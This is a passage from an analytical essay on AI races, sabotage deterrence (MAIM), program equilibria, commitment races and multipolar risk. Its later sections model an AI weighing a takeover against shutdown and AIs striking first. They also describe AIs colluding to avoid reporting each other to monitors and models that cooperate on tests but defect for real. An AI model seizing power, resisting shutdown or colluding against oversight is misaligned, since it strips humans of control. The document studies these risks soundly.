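A rival's development of superintelligence could be an extreme case of a rapid shift in power. Suppose A thinks that B will develop it with probability q, and that A's chance of winning a later war would then fall from 0.6 to zero. If B fails, A's chance stays at 0.6. With the earlier figures, no credible offer can stop A from attacking if the combined losses from war are below 54q − 4.

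| A's estimate that B will succeed | A attacks if the combined cost of war is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 23 |
| 100% | 50 |

A state that thinks superintelligence is very unlikely has almost no reason to fight over it, while a state that is certain it will arrive would accept a war that destroyed nearly half of what the two sides were fighting over. On these figures, though, even certainty would not justify a nuclear war in which each side would lose everything.

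*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, gives several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Attacks may not eliminate a rival's AI programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless office work in a data centre.

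But the same paper does not treat these reasons as decisive. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining permanent supremacy, especially if it could see that the rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Taiwan is a further danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

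A war could also begin without anyone planning to stop a rival's AI. As AI speeds up warfare, commanders have less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground may be tempted to automate its nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this sort, known as "dead hand". Leaders who fear that a rival's AI could soon find their submarines or missile launchers might fire early in a crisis, even if they are wrong.

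Fearon thinks the fear will usually be mistaken, because a nuclear-armed state has many ways to preserve its ability to retaliate. In the numerical example, its position would then fall much less when a rival gained superintelligence, so it would have much less reason to attack beforehand. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that the technical facts may be reassuring, but notes that leaders act on what they believe. He advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces. He presumably had in mind statements like President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

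The collection's contributors disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody is sure what rivals can do, and that a quick and open race could therefore make war less likely. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes everyone cut corners. Powell's mechanism supports Brundage on one point, since a quick shift in power leaves little time to compensate the side that is losing it.

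The same logic could apply between humans and an AI. If humans fear that an AI will soon be too strong to shut down, they have reason to shut it down now, and an AI that expects this has reason to act first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that both might strike even if both would rather cooperate.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

An attack on a rival's AI project need not be a full-scale war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to threaten sabotage instead, and they think this threat could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It is meant to work as follows:

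1. A state discovers that a rival is trying to build a superintelligence, for example through spies or by watching its data centres.
2. It concludes that it is in danger whatever happens next. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains, a rival that kept control of the system could undermine other states' security, and one that lost control could endanger everybody.
3. It threatens to disable the project, probably starting with cyberattacks. IAPS describes physical strikes on computing and power facilities as a further possibility.
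4. The rival expects the sabotage to work and does not attempt to build the system in the first place.

MAIM is a prediction as well as a proposal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) starts from the premise that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If states will threaten sabotage anyway, it makes sense to arrange matters so that the threats are clear and rarely have to be carried out.

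The threat of sabotaging a rival's AI project is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. A state that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, whereas a state whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only some data centres and time. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 to a developer, a peaceful world without superintelligence is worth 40, and a sabotaged project is worth −10. The developer will hold back only if it expects sabotage to succeed at least about 55% of the time.

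That condition is hard to meet because several things have to go right for the saboteur. If there is an 80% chance that it notices the project in time, a 60% chance that it dares to act and a 70% chance that the sabotage works, the overall chance of success is only 34%, so the developer would go ahead.

If sabotage might lead to a war, failure looks much worse to the developer. A 30% chance of being stopped is enough to deter a developer that values failure at −100. So when sabotage is unreliable, MAIM has to rely on fear of the wider war it was supposed to avoid.

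### What could go wrong with sabotage

Critics responded to MAIM within weeks. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025) replied with *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote a commentary for RAND, and Mueller discussed the subject again in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues.

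A state can deter a rival by threatening sabotage only if it can see what the rival is doing. Outsiders can see a huge data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it, and a project to build a superintelligence may look to them much like a project to build the next commercial model. Spies might know the difference, but to deter its rival the state would have to reveal what its spies had found without exposing them.

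Even with good information, states would have to agree on when a project had gone too far. Nuclear deterrence has some fairly clear red lines, such as the launch of a missile, but AI capabilities grow gradually, and a threat that applies only once a system is improving itself rapidly might come too late to carry out. Mueller adds that a precise red line has a drawback, because an opponent then knows exactly how close it can safely come. He also notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to enforce their own red lines in the past ten years.

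Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that deterrence worked in the Cold War despite great uncertainty about what would trigger a war. A developer that doesn't know how far it can go without provoking an attack may be cautious. This is a fair point about a developer that is content with the present situation, but one that thinks its rival is about to win may be willing to test how far it can go.

Spreading AI development across many sites makes it harder to sabotage. If a saboteur has to disable ten sites and has an independent 90% chance of success at each, its chance of disabling them all is only about 35%. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it difficult to cripple. Delaying a project by a few months might be enough, since that could let the saboteur's own side catch up, but the saboteur would have to keep causing delays for as long as its rival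 stayed ahead.

A developer could also make its project easier to attack so that rivals have less to fear from it. Mueller sees this as one way to reassure them, but one that obviously conflicts with defence, because a country cannot both harden its data centres to deter attacks and leave them exposed to calm its rivals. In the United States, private companies own the data centres and may not want to leave them open to attack.

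Escalation is the most serious objection. Mueller expects leaders to hesitate before they bomb a great power's infrastructure, but a cyberattack or a bribed engineer costs little and may be hard to trace. Because such attacks are cheap, they can be tempting even when they are unlikely to succeed. But if the victim discovers who did it, it may retaliate more violently than the attacker expected. Retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is behind in AI, which might willingly lose some of its own AI industry to damage its rival's much better one.

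Having more powers makes some of these problems worse. The unilateralist's curse applies to sabotage too, since a project may be sabotaged if just one of the rivals watching it mistakes harmless work for a bid for dominance. With more suspects, the victim might also blame the wrong country. But several rivals are more likely than one to notice a real bid, unless each relies on the others to keep watch.

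Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. Burdette and Hiwot Demelash studied the question for RAND in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Mueller suggests that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies find out what works, then steal or copy the results and try to use them better. Its leaders might also doubt that the US government could control a powerful AI built by a private American laboratory.

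Other proposals would replace sabotage with an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) among the calls for international restrictions on superintelligence or a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI. An agreed limit would make clear to everybody what counted as a violation, which MAIM does not. States would still have to detect violations and decide how to respond.

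### Can a leader promise not to use its advantage?

The leading state could also try to remove its rivals' reason to attack. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI allowed it to. They call such a threat "trampling".

The proposal is aimed at governments, even though private companies build the AI, because rivals may not see much difference between a company and its government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the victories as evidence of American state power.

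A government can't show good intentions just by making a sacrifice. Suppose a preventive war would do 20 units of harm to the United States, and trampling its rivals would be worth 100 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. If a gesture would prevent the war, a restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 units to make it. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 120, because it also wants the chance to trample its rivals later. The aggressive government would therefore imitate any gesture the restrained one was willing to make.

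A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, because it falls only on a government that does so. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when the government bears the burden and whether that burden depends on its later behaviour.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Effect on an aggressive government |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | None; it pays and waits |
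| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | None; it pays and waits |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Restrains it if the penalty is at least 100 |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | Restrains it if the deposit is at least 100 |

The penalties for breaking a promise would have to be enormous. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and a state that dominated the world would have little to fear from other states' disapproval. A deposit that seems huge today might also be trivial to an economy that AI had made many times larger. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem". The leaders who made a promise may also be replaced or lose their good intentions, so rivals have to worry about what a later government would do.

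Patell and Guest suggest some unusual deposits. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Weapons could be designed to work only in response to an attack, or key American systems could shut down automatically after an American first strike. Each idea needs inspections that nobody can yet carry out and safeguards against deception by either side, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

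Their more ordinary measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, appointing officials known for restraint, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. A law modeled on a 2014 war powers bill, which covered operations expected to last more than a week, might not apply to a first strike with AI-designed weapons, because the strike could be over in an afternoon.

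Weak measures may be enough to prevent war if rivals are already uncertain. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 20 in a preventive war. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is more than 20%. If it sees a 40% chance that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and a 50% chance that it would then misuse that power, the overall chance is exactly 20%. Persuading the rival that the chance of misuse is only 40% lowers the overall chance to 16%, which is enough to prevent the war. The promise also needs to hold only until the rival catches up or the balance changes in some other way.

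Hendrycks and Khoja are much less hopeful because they think states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. Their own analysis suggests that reassurance has little chance with a rival that is sure of American dominance and sure that the United States would abuse it, but a good chance with one that doubts either.

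Other strong states could make a leading state's reassurances more credible. A leader loses little by breaking its word to one rival if nobody is left who can punish it, but it risks a good deal if two or three other states could still cut off trade, join forces or retaliate. This works only while the leader's advantage is too small for it to ignore them all.

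## Could advanced minds keep agreements that states cannot?

The American promises that Patell and Guest discuss are weak because a government cannot prove what it will do next year. An AI system might be able to, because it consists of code and stored numbers that another party could in principle read, copy and run. AI systems that could prove what they know and bind themselves to their promises might avoid wars that states would fight.

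Suppose A and B dispute a satellite network worth 100, which is useless unless one side controls all of it. With the same odds and costs as in the earlier bargaining example, a war is worth 55 to A and 35 to B. Both sides would do better with a lottery that A wins 60% of the time, which is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. States could hold this lottery today, but the loser would get nothing and so would do better to fight. An indivisible prize is therefore dangerous mainly because nobody can make the loser accept the result.

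Secrets raise a similar difficulty. In an earlier example, B could not reveal that it had broken into A's computers without losing its advantage. Two AIs could give their secrets to a program that both had inspected, which would work out the odds, announce a division and erase what it had read. A might still guess what had happened and repair its computers, so the division would have to bind A as soon as the program announced it. The solution therefore depends mostly on whether the AIs can make binding commitments. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton found in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022) that agents who can tie disclosure to such commitments can in principle reach efficient agreements.

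### Programs that read one another

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how readable code can make a promise credible. Two players face a single prisoner's dilemma, and each submits a program that can read the other's before choosing. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two copies of this program get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the first player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing only its own program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, unlike in the ordinary game.

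Tennenholtz also proved that programs like this can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Readable code therefore makes a deal possible but does not determine which deal the players will make. In this game each player's minimum is 1, so mutual defection is an equilibrium, and so is an outcome where A always cooperates and B defects half the time, which gives A 1 and B 2.5.

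A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. If two developers wrote the same rule in different programming languages, their programs would defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and it is not obvious that either will find a proof. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter:

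1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true.
2. The formal system in which the FairBots search can verify that reasoning. It can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true.
3. Löb's theorem holds that a system able to prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, and both FairBots cooperate.

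Two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them in different languages. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the formal system it uses proves only true statements. Barasz and colleagues also describe a tougher version, PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone.

A real computer cannot search for proofs forever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell studied programs with a limit on proof length in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). One such program defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and two copies of it still cooperate if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) paired this program with one that cooperates unless it can prove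 that its opponent will defect. They found that the first program defects and the second cooperates, whatever the limit.

A program can also fail to prove that another would cooperate with it, even when that is true. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with every program except the trusting one. It would cooperate with the suspicious program, but nobody knows whether the suspicious program could prove this within its limit.

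Simulation is another way to predict an opponent. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer analyse it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). If two programs simulated each other, each simulation would contain another and they would never finish. To avoid this, a program can cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations contains 20 programs on average before one cooperates outright and the others copy it. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the number grows out of control. A world of several powers would therefore need a more complicated method.

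### Is that the program it is really running?

All these results assume that a player reads the program that will actually make the decision. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what their program does without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

Testing the other program is not enough if it can recognise a test, because it could cooperate on every test and defect when the decision is real. Today's AI models are also far harder to analyse than these toy programs. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can prove from them that it will keep a treaty.

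But partial knowledge might be enough. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs, each of which cooperated when confident enough that its partner was suitable. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent that a signal removed. When programs needed 80% confidence, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate at 14% transparency, while those that needed certainty required complete transparency.

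These thresholds apply to eight particular programs and depend on one assumed answer to an open question in logic. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no single threshold. A program that acts on partial knowledge can also be wrong, so it lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

Language models can already write programs for open-source games, in which players can read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models do this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies. Readable code makes deception easier to detect but doesn't guarantee that anyone will detect it.

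### Merging two goals into one

AI systems might also solve the commitment problem by merging, which means replacing themselves with a single agent. The new agent's goal would combine theirs, weighted according to each side's bargaining power. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in 2019 that merging might let AIs coordinate much more easily than humans can.

In the earlier example of a rising power, A attacked because B could not commit to keep sharing the disputed income. If they instead merged into one agent that devoted 60 of the 100 units of income to A's goal and 40 to B's, both goals would get more than the 55 and 35 they could expect from a war. The deal would survive the shift in power because no separate B would remain to demand new terms.

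The two sides have to be careful how they combine their goals. If each values income in proportion to its amount, an agent that maximises 0.6 times A's income plus 0.4 times B's will give everything to A, because each unit counts for more when A receives it. An agent that maximises the product a⁰·⁶ × b⁰·⁴, where a and b are their incomes, will split the total 60 to 40.

The main objection to merging is that verification is hard. B could report a false goal, or keep a hidden copy of itself that still has its original goal. Neither side would let the other build the merged agent alone. They could build it together and transfer their resources gradually, so that a betrayal at any point would gain little. But some assets, such as command of a nuclear arsenal, are hard to transfer gradually.

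The prospect of a merger also gives both sides a reason to cheat beforehand. If bargaining power depends on military strength, each might spend 10 on weapons to get a larger weight. If these efforts cancel out, the weights stay the same but only 80 is left to divide, with 48 going to A's goal and 32 to B's. Both amounts are less than the sides could have expected from an immediate war. To avoid this, they would have to fix the weights early, before they could verify much about each other.

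### Hardware that shows what it is computing

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe a technology that might show which program is running. Each AI chip would have a second processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, that could confirm facts about the chip's work, such as the size of a model trained on it, without revealing everything else. The processor could also block computations that broke agreed rules.

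The second use would make a promise hard to withdraw. Chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states had signed them cryptographically, so no state could change them alone. A state that could manufacture its own chips could still leave by building chips without this restriction, but that would take time and give the others a chance to respond.

Aarne and Petrie suggest several "balance of power guarantees" to prevent one state from getting too far ahead. Only some of them need the special hardware.

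| What states would guarantee | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Limits on model size, training data or computing power used for training | Better algorithms get more from the same inputs, and a state with more chips can find them faster |
| Limits on total data-centre computing power | Inspectors have to track chips, and algorithms still improve |
| Limits on measured capabilities | Developers must be unable to fool the tests, and a state with more chips can still run more copies |
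| Shared access to leading models | Hard to enforce without a trusted third party |
| A veto for each bloc over other blocs' AI chips or training runs | A veto over particular training runs is hard to build |
| A single international project for the most advanced AI | Politically very demanding |
| Limits on the size of armed forces | AI might add military power without new weapons, for example through hacking |

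The veto resembles the threat of sabotage in MAIM, but a state would switch off its rival's chips instead of attacking them. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use the veto mainly as a bargaining tool, to make a leading state slow down or share its technology.

A leading state might prefer to offer a "sovereignty guarantee", a promise that its AI will not threaten other states' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents, because it could then keep most of its lead. A lagging state has good reason to refuse, because it would be far behind and in a poor position to bargain by the time somebody invented an unforeseen weapon. Checking the promise might also require watching the leader's entire research effort.

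Rivals would first have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a processor for the same device, which would shut down if the processors' outputs differed. They also propose testing one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If somebody tampered with 1,000 devices, these tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But a thief might need to tamper with only one device to extract a powerful model, and the tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it. The system is therefore better suited to preventing large-scale secret training than to keeping every dangerous model under control.

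### Commitment races

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019), Kokotajlo warned that agents might rush to commit themselves before their rivals did, with disastrous results.

The game of chicken shows why. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve. But if both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash. The table gives payoffs for two AIs that can each bind themselves to a demand, with A's payoff first. An AI that has not bound itself gives in to one that has.

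| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A binds itself** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A thinks there is a probability p that B is binding itself at the same time, binding itself is worth (1 − p) − 10p to A, and staying flexible is worth −p. A therefore does better by binding itself whenever p is below 10%. In the equilibrium where both act alike, each binds itself 10% of the time and they crash 1% of the time. If the winner gains 5 and the loser loses 5, instead of 1, each binds itself half the time and the chance of a crash rises to 25%.

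More intelligence does not obviously help. An AI that studies its rival carefully may discover that the rival has already committed itself to a threat, and then its best choice is to give in. It may want to commit to its own threat before it finds out, when it knows least about whether that threat is wise. Two very fast AIs could reach this point long before any human noticed a dispute.

Conditional commitments are safer. An AI could bind itself to refuse unfair demands and accept fair ones, which would remove the reward for threatening it. But the two sides may disagree about what is fair. Suppose two AIs, A and B, can share 100 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. A thinks it deserves 60 because it contributes more, while B thinks each should get 50. If each has bound itself to its own view, they both get nothing.

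They could soften these commitments. If A demands 60, B could accept with a probability slightly below five in six, so that A gets a little under 50 on average and gains nothing by asking for more than half. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed strategies of this kind. They prevent exploitation and save most deals, but in this example about one deal in six still fails.

Clifton and several co-authors similarly found in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) that learning methods that usually produce cooperation could fail when agents had learned different ideas of a fair outcome. In later work with Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton argued that highly capable AIs could still fight if they were unable to make credible commitments, or were able to but had no incentive to do so. An AI might also value harming its rival as an end in itself, and then perhaps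 no bargain that spares the rival would satisfy it.

Tennenholtz's result makes this worry more serious, because readable programs can support both an equal split and a bargain that gives one side nearly all the gains. Each side therefore has a reason to publish its program first. The AIs or their developers could reduce the danger by agreeing on how to negotiate, but only if they did so before anyone published a binding demand.

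### Coalitions against a conqueror

Weaker agents can also keep the peace by uniting against any agent that tries to dominate them. Suppose a leading AI has a strength of 40 and three rivals have 20 each. Under the earlier formula for contests, with m set at 3, the leader would have an 89% chance of beating one rival, a 50% chance against two fighting together, and a 23% chance against all three.

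Each rival would prefer to let the others fight the leader, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did with Germany in the 1930s. AIs that could verify one another's programs could avoid this by each binding itself to fight only if the others had done the same. But one rival could join the leader, and together they would beat the others 77% of the time. Without a binding promise, that ally would have to fear being attacked next. A leader that can bind itself can promise the ally safety and a share of the gains, so better commitments help conquerors find allies as well as helping defenders unite.

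Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, is more pessimistic. He conjectures that if even one of several advanced AIs has nothing to lose by seizing power, it could destabilize the whole system, because others would attack first or join the fight. He leaves proving this to future work, but he does argue that peace between one AI and one human authority is stable only if the AI would lose by seizing power.

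In that simpler model, an AI receives a reward of 1 each period and discounts the future by 1% a period. If humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down each period, staying obedient is worth about 50. Seizing power is worth 99 minus any losses from the takeover. The model assumes that an attempt always succeeds, but a coalition could make it fail. If a failed attempt is worth nothing and a successful one involves no losses, the AI needs about a 51% chance of success to justify trying. The leader that faced three united rivals had only a 23% chance. So a coalition can remove the incentive to seize power that the conjecture depends on, even if every AI's goals stay the same.

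Human restraint can have the same effect. If the chance of a shutdown falls from 1% to 0.1% per period, obedience is worth about 91 to the AI, which then gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 92%. But humans would also be slower to stop an AI that had already begun to cause harm.

### Would the law protect humans?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that humans should care more about sharing laws with future machines than about sharing values with them. Machines with many different goals would need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law protected human property, an attack on humans would weaken the law the machines relied on.

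Suppose three AIs, each with property worth 100, could seize human property worth 30 and gain 10 each. If the seizure raised each AI's own risk of losing everything to the others by 15 percentage points, each would face an expected loss of 15, and they would leave the humans alone. If the risk rose by only 5 points, they would go ahead. Humans are therefore safer when the AIs think one of them could be the next victim.

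Humans could lose this protection if AIs run programs that can verify one another. AIs that can guarantee their own safety through readable code or a merged goal need not fear the precedent set by seizing human property. Their laws could work very well among themselves without covering humans. Similarly, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where no African rulers took part.

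The cooperation that keeps AIs at peace could also defeat attempts to supervise them. Duclaux and colleagues focus on methods in which AIs check one another's work, where cooperating means not reporting each other. In their simulations, greater transparency between the programs therefore produces more collusion. They cite reports that some agents in the Hugging Face break-in ended their own runs to get information for others. People might want AIs to be transparent to human inspectors but much less so to one another.

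In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that without these rights, humans and AIs with conflicting goals are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side has reason to attack first. Small, repeated trades would give both sides something to lose by fighting, and courts would make larger trades possible.

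An AI has more reason to keep the peace while humans have something to sell. If it gains 5 a year from trade and discounts the future at 10%, continued peace is worth 50 to it, more than a seizure worth 40. If machines take over most of the work that humans did and the AI's gains from trade fall to 3 a year, peace is worth only 30, less than the seizure. Humans would then need another source of bargaining power, such as control over chip factories or a veto built into the chips, and they would have to secure it while the AIs still needed their help.

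## Is one dominant power safer than several?

Several advanced intelligences could keep the peace among themselves and still exclude humans from it. A single dominant power has no equals to bargain with, so safety depends on its goals and competence. Some writers would still accept that risk, because one power can solve problems that rivals create for each other.

Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes 1,000 fish farms that share a lake. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1, and a filter that stops the waste costs $300. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farm that removes its filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to its own waste, while the other farms together lose $999. Every farm has the same incentive, and once all of them have removed their filters, each earns nothing. Alexander calls such situations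 multipolar traps. A single owner of the lake would install the filters.

In the same way, a dominant power could end a race to superintelligence and enforce rules on dangerous technology. Even *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues for taking a world of many powers more seriously, lists the spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberweapons among that world's risks. If 1,000 groups could engineer a pandemic, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one would be about 10% a year and more than 99% over 50 years. A power that could inspect every laboratory might reduce that risk to almost nothing.

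### What competition selects for

Another argument for a single power applies even if rivals never fight. Bostrom made it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which imagines digital minds that can copy themselves. Some spend part of their resources on art, humour and play, while others spend everything on work and reproduction. If art and play don't help a mind compete, the hard workers gradually become almost the whole population. In another scenario, minds hand over one mental task after another to more efficient software, until the economy is highly productive and perhaps nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom thought only a singleton could reliably prevent these outcomes, because a group that chose restraint when others didn't would become a smaller part of the world.

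Even a small difference in growth rate can eventually make one population much larger than another. Suppose two populations start at equal size. One grows by 3% a year, and the other spends some of its resources on things it enjoys and grows by 2%. After t years, the first is (1.03/1.02)ᵗ times as large as the second.

| Years | Share of the faster population | Share of the slower population |
|---|---|---|
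| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 73% | 27% |
| 200 | 88% | 12% |
| 300 | 95% | 5% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

Neither population has attacked the other, and after 500 years the slower-growing one is about 20,000 times its original size. Its falling share of the total does it no harm as long as there is room for both. But if the two must share a fixed 200 units of resources, the slower one's portion falls from 100 units to 1.5.

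Even if the fast growers started with 1% of the total, they would be the majority after about 470 years. Populations of AI systems might change much more quickly. With growth rates of 30% and 20%, the shift that took 500 years would take 61.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software learns to do managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than people can follow. They sell goods so cheaply that nobody can prove in court that the companies harm consumers. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

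Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, the banks automate too, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off. Shutting down or repairing one company would change little because others would take its place.

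Critch's story depends on his further assumption that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training that nobody fully understands. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could automate as fully and trade as fast as its competitors, and still refuse to use up the air its shareholders breathe. Without the assumption, the story would work only if the companies were in a trap like that of the fish farms, where each does a little damage to something they all share. A law could fix that if anyone were still able to enforce it.

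In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why enforcement might fail. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist. For example, a company with no employees can lobby a government that no longer depends on income tax.

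This argument is less favourable to a single power than Bostrom's. A world government that got its work, revenue and police from AI would need its citizens no more than a company would. It would face no pressure from competitors, but its citizens could no longer move to a rival that treated them better.

### Can good values survive competition?

Millidge, who expects several powers, replies that competition produced human values. Cooperative groups defeat lone fighters, so affection and trust help animals survive, and anger helps a group punish cheats. Competition also doesn't always make everyone alike. Plankton have competed in the oceans for a very long time without one kind taking over, because when one species becomes very common, others can specialise against it.

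Millidge thinks AIs might cooperate even better than humans, since they could share their thoughts directly and remember every betrayal. But he says cooperative values develop under certain conditions, such as roughly equal power, gains from trade and repeated dealings. Humans and superintelligences might soon have very unequal power, and perhaps little to gain from trading with each other. People evolved to cooperate with one another, but they still keep billions of chickens in cages. Competition might therefore lead AIs to treat each other decently without leading them to treat humans the same way.

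*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. It claims that niceness could win if people were only 95% selfish. In the fish farm example, however, a farmer who counts each dollar his neighbours lose as 5 cents would still remove his filter, because he gains $299 and the $999 of damage to the others counts as only about $50 to him. To keep the filter, he would have to count each dollar as about 30 cents. A 5% concern for others would stop him only if they lost at least 20 times what he gained. Disasters that kill millions easily meet that condition, so a little kindness may do more to prevent them than to prevent everyday pollution.

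Selection also needs lasting differences in growth, and different goals alone might not produce them. Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) discusses Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. For example, one agent might want to fill the universe with happy beings and another with paperclips. Both need resources and defences first, so the agent that wants happy beings can copy everything the other does until it is time to spend what they have gathered. Its values then don't put it at a competitive disadvantage, although it may have to postpone creating happy beings for a very long time.

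The outcome also depends on whether the things people value take a share of their resources or a fixed amount. In the earlier example, the slower population gave up a percentage point of growth every year. Suppose it starts with 100 units and instead spends 1 unit a year, however rich it becomes. It grows by 2% in the first year, but that unit soon becomes a trivial part of its resources, and after 500 years its share is 40% instead of 0.8%. Keeping several billion humans alive and comfortable on one planet probably takes something closer to a fixed amount, so an AI that protected them might fall slightly behind at the start and then keep pace.

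Carlsmith separates two problems that writers on this subject often treat as one. In the first, such as an arms race or a fish-farm trap, everyone would prefer a different outcome, so an agreement could help them all. He is fairly optimistic about such agreements. The second problem is that some agents might want nothing except growth. He calls these agents "locusts" and imagines one that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to make paperclips would sign a treaty against this waste because it needs the material, but a locust wouldn't, since it is already getting what it wants.

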